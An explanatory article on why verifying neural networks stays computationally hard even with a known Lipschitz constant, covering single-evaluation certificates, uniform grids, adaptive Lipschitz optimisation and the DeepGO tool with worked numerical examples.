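# Why verifying neural networks stays computationally hard even when the Lipschitz constant is known

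## What does it mean to verify a network, and what does a Lipschitz constant tell you?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in a given region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be tested individually. The proof must instead use the network's weights, or some fact that relates the output at one input to the outputs nearby. A Lipschitz constant provides such a fact by limiting how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Research on verification grew rapidly from around 2017, and an annual competition has compared the available tools since 2020. Its organisers still call verification an open problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

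### The network, the box and the margin

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a non-linear function, the activation, to the result. The most common activation in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

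A network that reads handwritten digits might take as input a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or n = 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It outputs ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. If it correctly answers "7" for some image x₀, we can ask whether it would still answer "7" if someone changed every pixel by up to r. Many networks would not, even when r is small. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic image for which a slight change turns the answer from "go right or straight" into "go left or straight".

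The altered images fill a box. Each of the 784 values ranges over an interval of width D = 2r around its original value, or a little less where the interval would run past black or white. The box is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ r, where the maximum norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. The other common norm is the Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which makes the region a ball.

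Define the margin function m(x) as the score of "7" at x minus the highest of the other nine scores at x. The network classifies x as "7" wherever m(x) is positive. Verifying the network therefore means determining whether m(x) > 0 for every x in the box, or equivalently whether the minimum of m over the box is positive. A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) similarly describes verifiers as minimising score differences over the region and checking the signs.

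Besides images, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, have in mind controllers for physical systems, whose outputs must stay within hard safety limits. If the output has to satisfy several linear inequalities at once, m can be the smallest amount by which any of them holds. Liu and colleagues note that max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so taking a maximum or minimum adds little computation, and m is itself a ReLU network slightly larger than the original.

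A positive minimum proves that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that when a network is confidently wrong at x₀, there may be a valid proof that it stays wrong all around x₀.

### What counts as an answer

Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". A complete method never returns "unknown", and its "violated" is always right. An exact verifier is sound and complete and always finishes. It must be right however small the margin, so it must return "holds" for a minimum of 0.0000001 and "violated" for a minimum of −0.0000001.

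An ε-accurate procedure has an easier job because it only has to find the minimum of m to within ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the procedure returns the lowest value of m it has found, with a guarantee that the true minimum is at most 0.1 lower. A result of 0.3 proves safety, since the minimum must be at least 0.2. A result of −0.02 comes with an input that violates the property. A result of 0.05 leaves the case open, because the true minimum could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes several methods that work towards such a result by tightening an upper and a lower bound until they nearly meet.

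Many tools compute only a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the network is safe. If it is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the tool has to return "unknown". This makes the test sound but incomplete. Interval bound propagation, the method of this kind that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the computation with an interval and passes the intervals through the layers. Each layer tends to make the intervals wider than necessary, and the excess builds up in a deep network. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that recent tools commonly give up completeness to keep soundness and speed, since a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. The scoring at the 2026 competition follows the same priorities. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer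 earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Testing is the remaining option, and the weakest one for proving safety. A tester runs the network on many inputs from the box, chosen at random or by a search for low margins. An input with a negative margin proves that the network is unsafe on the box, and anyone can check it by running the network once. But even a million inputs with positive margins don't prove safety unless something is known about the inputs in between.

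Methods also differ in how much access they have to the network. A black-box method can only run the network on chosen inputs and record the outputs. A white-box method can also use the weights, as Meng and colleagues assume throughout their survey. Someone who can run the network but otherwise knows only its Lipschitz constant has black-box access plus one extra fact.

Exact verification is usually described as NP-hard. Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. They consider polynomial growth, such as n², manageable, but not exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence. "Does some input in the box violate the property?" is such a problem, with the violating input as the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. No polynomial-time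 algorithm exists for such a problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable "yes" answers is also quickly solvable. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. This result concerns the worst case, but in the same paper they also proved several properties of real networks, with 300 ReLUs each, intended for use onboard aircraft.

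### What the constant says about unseen inputs

A number L is a Lipschitz constant for m on a region, with respect to a chosen norm, if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

One input variable is enough to see what this buys. Suppose L = 5, and two evaluations give m(0) = 2 and m(0.5) = 1. Going right from 0, the margin can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, so m(x) ≥ 2 − 5x. Going left from 0.5, the same reasoning gives m(x) ≥ 1 − 5(0.5 − x). The two lines cross at x = 0.35, at height 0.25, so m is at least 0.25 on the whole interval and two evaluations have dealt with infinitely many inputs. Now move the second point to 0.8 and let the value there again be 1. The lines cross at x = 0.5, at height −0.5, and the interval is undecided. For two points a < b in general, the lowest value that m could take between them is

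(m(a) + m(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

No argument from the same data can improve on this, because the V-shaped function that follows the two lines has Lipschitz constant L and passes through both measured values.

Any number larger than a Lipschitz constant is also a Lipschitz constant. The smallest one is the supremum of |m(x) − m(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct points in the region, which is how Huang and colleagues define the best constant. For a ReLU network with one input, it is the steepest slope. The function 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 2 − |x|, has smallest constant 1, but 5 is also a Lipschitz constant for it. A proof that uses an upper bound on the smallest constant is still valid but gives a weaker result. A number below the smallest constant makes the Lipschitz inequality false for some pair of points, so any proof that relies on it may fail.

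Most networks have a finite Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues list fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid and softmax layers as Lipschitz continuous, and a stack of such layers is also Lipschitz continuous. The main exception today is the standard attention layer in transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that its output can change at an unbounded rate when its inputs are unbounded.

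### One evaluation, one safe radius

A single evaluation at x₀ gives m(x₀), and the definition then implies m(x) ≥ m(x₀) − L · ‖x − x₀‖ for every x in the region. If m(x₀) > 0, this bound is positive whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < m(x₀)/L, so every input in the region closer to x₀ than that is safe. For example, a margin of 2 with L = 5 certifies every radius below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the bound is zero, so it doesn't rule out a tie between two classes.

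The test takes only one run of the network and one division, which is why it is popular. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave an early version for differentiable classifiers in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the radius for general p-norms, which include the Euclidean and maximum norms. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a slightly finer form, with a separate constant for each competing class, and puts the running time at milliseconds per input.

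Some authors state the constant for the whole vector of scores rather than for m itself, and the formula then needs a correction factor. If the score vector has constant L in the Euclidean norm, the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast, so Brau and colleagues divide the margin by √2 · L. In the maximum norm, the factor is 2.

A large margin means little unless you also know the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, changes around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, so any Lipschitz constant for it must be at least 10.2/0.07, or roughly 146. A second network, designed so that its score vector has constant 1, certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph. Its margin there must be only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet-56's.

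The norm also has to match the region. Suppose the 0.4 from the example is a Euclidean radius, but the region allows every pixel of the digit image to change by up to r. Changing all 784 pixels by r moves the image a Euclidean distance of √784 · r = 28r, so the certificate covers only r below 0.4/28, or about 0.014. That is less than four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

The guarantee also assumes real arithmetic, while actual networks round their numbers. Murray found inputs that refute certificates from a formally verified program, even though the program did its own calculations exactly. For ordinarily trained networks, he found such inputs only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He then gave a digit classifier large biases chosen to cancel almost perfectly in real arithmetic. Of the 9,549 test images that the program certified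 at radius 0.3, 24 had a differently classified image within that distance. Borderline cases also cause problems for exact verifiers, and the 2026 competition has a special category for counterexamples that hold only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Rounding is a separate problem from the computational difficulty of verification, which is already present in exact arithmetic.

If the radius r is larger than m(x₀)/L, the test fails whether or not the network is safe. With m(x₀) = 2 and L = 5 as before, r = 0.5 gives a bound of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Two networks with a single input and x₀ = 0 show what can happen. The first computes 2 − 5·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(−x), which equals 2 − 5|x|, and its margin drops to −0.5 at the edge of the region. The second computes 2 + 5·ReLU(x), and its margin never falls below 2. Both have margin 2 at x₀ and a smallest possible constant of 5, so the test fails for both, although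 only the first is unsafe. The test fails on safe networks more often when the constant is overestimated or reflects steep behaviour far from x₀. Hein and Andriushchenko stress the second cause, since an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the transitions alone would determine its global constant.

With one input, a few more evaluations are enough to decide whether each network is safe. The first network has margin −0.5 at x = 0.5, which is a counterexample. The second has margin 2 at x = −0.5 and 4.5 at x = 0.5. The two-point formula then gives a lower bound of 0.75 on the left half of the interval and 2 on the right half, so the second network is safe. However, a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, compared with an interval's two endpoints. Computing a good L is itself difficult, but how much work remains if L is already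 known?

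## How does the constant turn an infinite check into a finite grid, and what does the grid cost?

Anyone who knows L can check a box by brute force. They divide the box into small cells, evaluate the margin function m once in each cell, and use L to bound m over the rest of the cell. The check is then finite, and the number of cells determines how much computation it takes.

### One evaluation per cell

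Take a box of width D along each of its n axes and cut every axis into q equal pieces. Each piece has length τ = D/q, the grid spacing, and the box falls into qⁿ cells. Let c be the centre of one cell. A point x in that cell differs from c by at most τ/2 in each coordinate, so its distance from c in the maximum norm is at most τ/2. If L is a Lipschitz constant for m in the maximum norm, then

m(x) ≥ m(c) − Lτ/2 for every x in the cell.

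Now evaluate m at all the centres and let M be the lowest value. The true minimum over the box can't be above M, because M is itself a value of m. It can't be below M − Lτ/2 either, because the inequality holds in every cell. So M is off by at most Lτ/2. To keep the error within ε, we need Lτ/2 ≤ ε, or τ ≤ 2ε/L. Pieces that short fit D/(2ε/L) times into an axis, and rounding up to a whole number gives

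q = ⌈DL/(2ε)⌉,

for a total of qⁿ evaluations. The outcome is an ε-accurate answer, which leaves the case open only if 0 < M ≤ ε.

DL is the most that m can change across the whole box, and 2ε is the most that it is allowed to change across a single cell. Their ratio is the number of cells needed along one axis. This number is modest for most networks, but the exponent makes the total number of cells large.

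### A worked example

The photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Let each value change by up to r = 8/255, eight steps on the usual brightness scale, which makes D = 16/255, or about 0.063. Let ε = 0.1.

With L = 10, DL/(2ε) is about 3.14, so q = 4. The grid has 4⁵ = 1,024 cells if only five of the input values may vary, 4⁸ = 65,536 if eight may vary, and 4³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁸⁴⁹, if all 3,072 may vary. A billion evaluations would be enough for at most 14 varying inputs.

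Halving the constant to L = 5 gives q = 2, which reduces the number of evaluations by a huge factor but still leaves about 10⁹²⁵. With L = 3 the fraction drops to 0.94, so q = 1 and a single evaluation at the centre of the box is enough for any n. This is the one-evaluation test from before, with a guaranteed error of at most L·r, or about 0.094.

The table shows these cases, and what happens when ε is half as large or L twice as large.

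| L | ε | q | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 32 | 256 | about 10⁹²⁵ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 1,024 | 65,536 | about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ |
| 10 | 0.05 | 7 | 16,807 | 5,764,801 | about 10²⁵⁹⁶ |
| 20 | 0.1 | 7 | 16,807 | 5,764,801 | about 10²⁵⁹⁶ |
| 20 | 0.05 | 13 | 371,293 | 815,730,721 | about 10³⁴²² |

Halving ε has the same effect as doubling L, because only their ratio matters. Apart from rounding, either change doubles q and multiplies the count by 2ⁿ, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for a photograph.

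The number of cells avoids growing exponentially with n only when one cell is enough, which here means L ≤ 2ε/D, or about 3.19. Just above that value, the count jumps from 1 to 2ⁿ. Cutting only some of the axes doesn't help if L is all we know. A cell that still spans the full width of the box along even one axis contains points at distance D/2 from its centre, so the guaranteed error stays at LD/2. Reducing it requires a cut along every axis, which already makes 2ⁿ cells. In high dimensions, a smaller constant therefore helps very little unless it brings q down to 1.

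The number of evaluations also depends on where in each cell the network is evaluated. Many authors use the corners of the cells, which takes q + 1 points per axis, when the centres give the same guarantee with q. The difference matters little for a few inputs, but for a photograph with 3,072 input values and q = 4, the corners outnumber the centres by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸. With q = 1, using corners raises the number of evaluations from 1 to 2³⁰⁷².

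These counts are all for a uniform grid, whose points are fixed in advance. A method that chooses each point based on earlier results may need fewer evaluations, so proving how many every black-box method must make requires a separate argument.

### The same grid in the Euclidean norm

Many published constants are for the Euclidean norm, where the farthest points of a cell from its centre are the corners, at a distance of √n·τ/2. This distance is the covering radius of the grid, the farthest that any point of the box can be from the nearest grid point. The error bound becomes L√n·τ/2, so the spacing has to be τ ≤ 2ε/(L√n), and

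q = ⌈√n·DL/(2ε)⌉.

The dimension now appears in both the exponent and the base. With a Euclidean constant of 10 and the same D and ε as before, a network with five inputs needs q = 8 and 32,768 evaluations, and one with eight inputs needs q = 9 and about 43 million. The photograph needs q = 174 and about 10⁶⁸⁸³ evaluations. One cell would suffice for the photograph only if L were below about 0.058.

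These counts are higher because a Euclidean constant of 10 guarantees less than a maximum-norm constant of 10. The Euclidean distance between two points is never smaller than their maximum-norm distance, so a constant that is valid in the maximum norm is also valid in the Euclidean norm. Converting a Euclidean constant to the maximum norm can increase it by a factor of √n. If m(x) = 10x₁, the smallest constant is 10 in both norms, so working in the Euclidean norm makes the grid spacing √n times smaller than necessary. If m(x) = 10(x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, the smallest Euclidean constant is still 10 but the smallest maximum-norm constant is 10√n, and the two grids are the same size.

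*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) gives a bound that makes better use of differences in steepness between coordinates by giving each coordinate its own constant Lₖ. If a cell extends rₖ to either side of its centre along axis k, then m differs from its value at the centre by at most L₁r₁ + … + Lₙrₙ anywhere in the cell. When all the rₖ are equal, this bound is never larger than the corresponding Euclidean one. It can also leave some axes uncut. If m is steep in three coordinates and the other terms add up to less than ε, cutting along those three axes is enough. But this bound requires knowing n constants instead of one, and it helps only if most of them are small.

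### Grids in practice

Grid checks of this kind predate the current wave of verification research. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, proposed one for aircraft fuel gauges. The European Patent Office's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), from the same patent family, has a priority date of 16 December 1999. In one example, a network replaces a look-up table that converts three numbers describing the fuel surface into the quantity of fuel in a tank. The procedure evaluates the network at uniformly spaced points and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound its output between them. If the bounds are too wide, the user reduces the spacing and repeats the check, reusing earlier values where possible. Zakrzewski calls this "not particularly elegant", but the guarantee covers every input in the domain. With three inputs, a grid with 100 cells per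 axis has only a million cells.

Certification depended on how far the network could stray from the table. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, therefore evaluates the difference between network and table at each grid point, then uses the growth rates of both to bound that difference between the points. For smooth activation functions, the patent adds a second Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the gradient can change. ReLU networks have no such constant, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

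The method is now common in control engineering, where the inputs are the state variables of a physical system, usually only a few. Engineers train a network as a "neural certificate", a function of the state that proves the system stable or safe if certain inequalities hold at every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, estimate that a grid for a box of width 1 needs roughly (L/ε)ⁿ points, which is the formula above without the factor of 2. They note that a path through the same box needs only about L/ε points because the exponent is the dimension of the set being covered, and a path is one-dimensional. They propose checking the certificate while the system runs, and only on the region it could reach next.

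Preciado's experiments show how quickly the number of grid points grows even in two dimensions. The certificate there is a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a system converge. Verifying it means checking the sign of one number at every state, so it fits the margin framework after a change of sign. In one experiment, the metric came from a network with two inputs and six hidden units, and the box was 4 units wide. Preciado used 8,001 points per axis, or 64 million in all, and 13 of 20 training runs ended with a certified metric. Only one of those 13 would still have passed on a grid of 2,001 points per axis. For one certified metric, L was 54.1 and the lowest margin on the grid was about 0.028. The deduction for the space between grid points was about 0.019, roughly two thirds of that margin.

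For a simpler family of metrics, built from polynomials, Preciado estimated how the grid would grow with dimension. The median ratio of the margin to L was 0.0057 in two dimensions. If that ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, the grid would need 2.5 × 10⁵ points for n = 2, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for n = 4 and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for n = 6. A billion points would be enough for three dimensions but not for four. The assumption of a fixed ratio is untested, but the ratio would have to increase a great deal with each added dimension to keep the number of points from growing.

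Since the number of grid points depends on this ratio, scaling the network doesn't reduce it. Dividing every score by ten divides both L and the margins by ten. Training for larger margins can also backfire. When Preciado trained polynomial metrics to reach the margin required by a coarse grid of 121 points per axis, all 20 runs failed. The certified constant rose along with the required margin, in one case by a factor of 9.9 million.

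Sometimes the property being verified requires a large L. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) studies controllers that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states with at least a given probability p, despite random disturbances. The usual certificate must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. For p = 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 to a million, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999 divided by the shortest distance between a starting state and an unsafe one. Badings and colleagues replaced the certificate with its logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. This change and tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants let them verify specifications at that level.

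Verifiers of this type needed tighter bounds because computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, and earlier ones used loose bounds. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a mesh check for railway power supplies that uses an estimated constant. The estimate could be too low, in which case the guarantee may not hold.

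### A grid for the maximum safe radius

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made the search over image changes finite without a Lipschitz constant, because pixel values have only 256 levels, though they called a search in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical". Their guarantee assumed steps small enough that no change of class could go undetected between the two ends of a step. In the later survey, Huang and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant can ensure this.

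Wu and colleagues built on that idea to estimate the maximum safe radius of an input x₀ instead of a margin. This radius is the distance from x₀ to its nearest adversarial example, the closest input to which the network gives a different answer. Their grid consists of all inputs in a neighbourhood of x₀ whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by a whole multiple of τ. Every point in the neighbourhood is within half a cell's diameter of the grid, which is τ/2 in the maximum norm and √n·τ/2 in the Euclidean norm. These are the same covering radii as before.

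Their theorem comes with a condition on the spacing. At every grid point, the safe radius that a single evaluation certifies must be at least half a cell's diameter, so that the predicted class can't change within that distance. (Wu and colleagues state a constant for each class score, and the L in this radius is the largest sum of the predicted class's constant and a rival's.)

Under this condition, searching the grid is enough. The nearest adversarial example x′ lies within half a cell's diameter of some grid point. The network gives that grid point the same class as x′, so it is also an adversarial example, and it is at most half a diameter farther from x₀ than x′ is. The distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial grid point therefore overestimates the maximum safe radius by at most half a cell's diameter.

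The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose there is one input, x₀ = 0, and m(x) = 1 − 2x, so L = 2 and the answer changes at x = 0.5. The certified radius at a grid point is its distance from 0.5. With τ = 0.2, the closest grid points are 0.4 and 0.6. Both are τ/2 = 0.1 away, so the condition just holds, and the theorem correctly places the safe radius between 0.5 and 0.6. With τ = 0.1, one grid point falls on 0.5 itself, where the margin is zero, so the condition fails. It also fails with τ = 0.03, because the grid point 0.51 is only 0.01 from the boundary, less than the required 0.015.

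The same thing happens in any dimension. A grid point at distance s from a decision boundary has a margin of at most L·s, so the condition limits the cell diameter to 2s. A finer grid lowers this limit because it brings some grid points closer to the boundary. Every point on the boundary is within half a cell diameter of a grid point, whose margin is therefore at most L times that half-diameter. The condition requires at least that much, so it can hold only with exact equality, as in the example with τ = 0.2, and for a real network that would be a coincidence.

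If the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example, it also contains a decision boundary, so the theorem almost never applies when there is a radius to estimate. It applies when the whole neighbourhood is safe with some margin, and the grid then proves that the neighbourhood is safe.

Doubling the Lipschitz constant L halves the grid spacing τ, which multiplies the number of grid points by about 2ⁿ. Wu and colleagues remark that the number of points is inversely proportional to L, but only the spacing is. Their complexity theorem correctly gives a running time that is polynomial in the radius of the neighbourhood divided by τ and exponential in n. They also say that verification is non-trivial even when the constant is known, because of high dimension and non-linearity.

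They explored the grid for an image as a game tree instead of evaluating all of it, and tightened an upper and a lower bound on the safe radius for as long as time allowed. They estimated that the tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images. For one handwritten "4", the bounds on the Euclidean safe radius were 0.012 and 2.84 after a few iterations.

### Why a grid alone is never exact

A grid settles the question once ε is smaller than |δ|, where δ is the true minimum of m over the box. If δ is positive, every value on the grid is at least δ, so M > ε, which proves safety. If δ is negative, some centre lies within τ/2 of the worst input, and the value there is at most δ + ε. This is negative because ε is smaller than |δ|, so that centre is a counterexample.

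We don't know δ in advance, but we can start with a large ε and keep halving it until the grid gives an answer. The earlier rounds add little to the total, because each round takes about 2ⁿ times as many evaluations as the one before. The total grows as δ shrinks. With L = 10 and D = 16/255 as before, a minimum of 0.001 may require 314 cells per axis, or about 3 × 10¹² evaluations for five inputs and 9 × 10¹⁹ for eight. A minimum of 10⁻⁷ may take more than 10³² evaluations with just five inputs. A grid with any fixed ε is therefore a sound but incomplete test, as Preciado says of the version used for contraction metrics.

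If δ = 0, the halving never ends unless a centre falls exactly on the worst input. For example, the one-input network m(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 equals |x − 1/3|, so L = 1 and the minimum is zero, at x = 1/3. When the interval is cut into 2, 4, 8 and more pieces, every centre is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so no centre is ever 1/3. The lowest value on the grid is therefore always positive but never larger than ε. No number of rounds will distinguish this network from one whose minimum is slightly above or slightly below zero, although it is clear from the two ReLU terms that the network reaches zero at 1/3.

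## Do methods that choose their test points adaptively escape the cost?

A uniform grid uses as many evaluations where the margin is high as where it is low. An adaptive method uses the values measured so far to put the next point where the minimum could still lie. With one input variable, this can avoid most of the evaluations. With many, the saving can still be large, but nearly all the published successes involve varying only a handful of inputs.

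### The sawtooth method

Piyavskii and Shubert published the standard adaptive method in 1972. It applies the two-point bound over and over. Take two neighbouring measured points a < b. The lines that fall from them with slopes −L and L meet at

x = (a + b)/2 + (m(a) − m(b))/(2L),

and their height there is (m(a) + m(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2. Across the whole interval these lines form a sawtooth that never rises above m. The lowest tip of the sawtooth is a lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest measured value is an upper bound. The method evaluates m at the lowest tip, which replaces one tooth with two shallower ones, and repeats this until the two bounds are at most ε apart. Both new tips lie halfway between the height of the old tip and the newly measured value.

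For example, the one-input network m(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 2·ReLU(0.3 − x) equals 0.2 + 2|x − 0.3|, so on the interval from 0 to 1 its minimum is 0.2 and its smallest Lipschitz constant is 2. Suppose we know only the upper bound L = 4 and want the minimum to within ε = 0.1. The endpoint values are m(0) = 0.8 and m(1) = 1.6, so the first tip is at x = 0.4 and has height −0.8.

| Step | New point | Value there | Height of both new tips | Lower bound | Upper bound |
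|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.425 | 0.2375 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.225 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0.225 |

Step 1 leaves two tips at −0.2, and the lower bound can't rise until the search has evaluated the network at both. After step 3 the lower bound is positive, so five evaluations are enough to prove the network safe. The search stops after step 5, when the bounds are 0.0875 apart and it has used seven evaluations. A uniform grid with the same guarantee needs 20 evaluations. If we had known the smallest Lipschitz constant, L = 2, the first tip would have been at the minimum and three evaluations would have been enough.

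But the saving depends on the function. Suppose m were 0.2 everywhere and we still knew only L = 4. All the teeth would be equally deep, so the search would have to halve every interval until none was wider than 0.05. That would take 33 evaluations, more than the grid needs.

### How much adaptivity saves in higher dimensions

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out the cost function by function. They treat maximisation, but the result carries over to minimisation with a change of sign. If m* is the minimum of m, a good adaptive method can find it and certify it to within ε with a number of evaluations at most proportional to

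∫ dx / (m(x) − m* + ε)ⁿ,

where the integral runs over the box. Parts of the box where the margin is well above its minimum contribute little. For a constant function the integrand is 1/εⁿ everywhere, and the number of evaluations is about (L/ε)ⁿ, as on a grid. Finding the minimum of a constant function takes one evaluation, but certifying it takes all the others, because m could dip in any place the search hasn't covered.

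Between these extremes, the number of evaluations depends mostly on the function's shape near its minimum. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, describe this shape with a number d* between 0 and n, which measures how fast the set of nearly minimal inputs shrinks as ε does. The number of evaluations grows like (1/ε) to the power d*, or like log(1/ε) if d* = 0. A function that rises from its minimum in a straight line in every direction has d* = 0, and a smooth bowl has d* = n/2, which is half the exponent of a grid. For a photograph, halving the exponent reduces the 10¹⁸⁴⁹ grid points computed earlier to about 10⁹²⁵ evaluations, which is still too many.

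Even d* = 0 doesn't guarantee that a few evaluations are enough, because these formulas describe growth as ε shrinks and omit factors that depend on n. One method that Bachoc and colleagues analyse, a certified version of the DOO algorithm, covers the box with cubes and evaluates m at their centres. It repeatedly takes the cube that could contain the best value and splits it into 2ⁿ smaller cubes. With 3,072 free inputs, the first split produces about 10⁹²⁵ cubes. Splitting along one axis at a time doesn't avoid this, for the same reason that a grid has to cut every axis.

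In the original method, choosing where to evaluate the network can also take longer than evaluating it, and DOO was designed to avoid this. In several dimensions, each measured point xᵢ contributes a cone, m(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖, and the lower bound at x is the height of the highest cone there. To choose the next point, the method must find the lowest point of this surface, which is itself a hard optimisation problem. Bouttier and colleagues relate it to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest of a set of points and takes time exponential in n to compute. Certified DOO uses one constant bound per cube instead, so it needs only about N log N time to handle N evaluations, according to Bachoc and colleagues.

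### DeepGO: searches inside searches

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, got round the cone problem differently. Their tool, DeepGO, never leaves one dimension. For two inputs it uses the identity

min over (x₁, x₂) of m(x₁, x₂) = min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of m(x₁, x₂).

The outer search runs the sawtooth method on φ. Whenever it needs a value of φ, it fixes x₁ and runs a complete inner search over x₂. With n inputs, the search has n levels, and only the innermost evaluates the network directly.

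The inner search finds φ(x₁) only to within some error ε₂. The outer search builds its sawtooth from these inexact values, so its bounds may be off by ε₂ in addition to its own stopping error ε₁. The total error is ε₁ + ε₂ for two levels and the sum of n such errors for n levels. Ruan and colleagues stress that this growth is only linear, but to keep the total within ε, each level has to be accurate to about ε/n, which makes every search longer.

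The number of evaluations multiplies with each level. If each search needs k values, two levels need k² runs of the network and n levels need kⁿ. Suppose there are eight inputs and every search behaves like the example in the table. An overall error of 0.1 requires each level to be accurate to 0.0125, which takes 11 evaluations per search rather than seven. The nested search would then need 11⁸ runs, or about 214 million. The uniform grid would need 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, which is about 120 times as many, but the number of runs for the nested search still grows exponentially with n.

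DeepGO can also keep all the one-dimensional searches open at once and run the next evaluation in whichever looks most promising, instead of finishing each inner search first. This avoids refining φ(x₁) at values of x₁ that turn out not to matter, but it doesn't reduce the number of levels of nesting.

The first experiment timed three tools on computing the output ranges of six ReLU networks to within 0.01. Each network had two inputs, which ranged over a square 10 units wide, and between 100 and 1,000 neurons. One had six layers. DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds per network. Reluplex took about two minutes and 14 minutes on the two smallest networks and timed out on the other four. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with mixed-integer programming, finished all six, taking between 1.9 seconds and almost 10 minutes on each. Ruan and colleagues copied the competitors' times from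 an earlier paper, which used a 23-core workstation more powerful than their own laptop. The hardware therefore didn't favour DeepGO, but the choice of problem did. Two inputs is close to the best case for a search over inputs, and Reluplex was built to answer yes-or-no questions, so it had to find each range by repeated bisection.

The second experiment used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Only 8 of the 196 pixels could vary, but each could take any value from black to white. Ruan and colleagues chose four such groups by hand and tested them on 20 images. In one test, a network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a "0", and DeepGO calculated that no setting of the eight pixels could bring this below 74.36%, with an error of at most five percentage points. No other digit could overtake it, so the network was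 safe for that group. In another, changing eight pixels could reduce the confidence in the correct digit to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe in every test. Ruan and colleagues give no running times for these tests.

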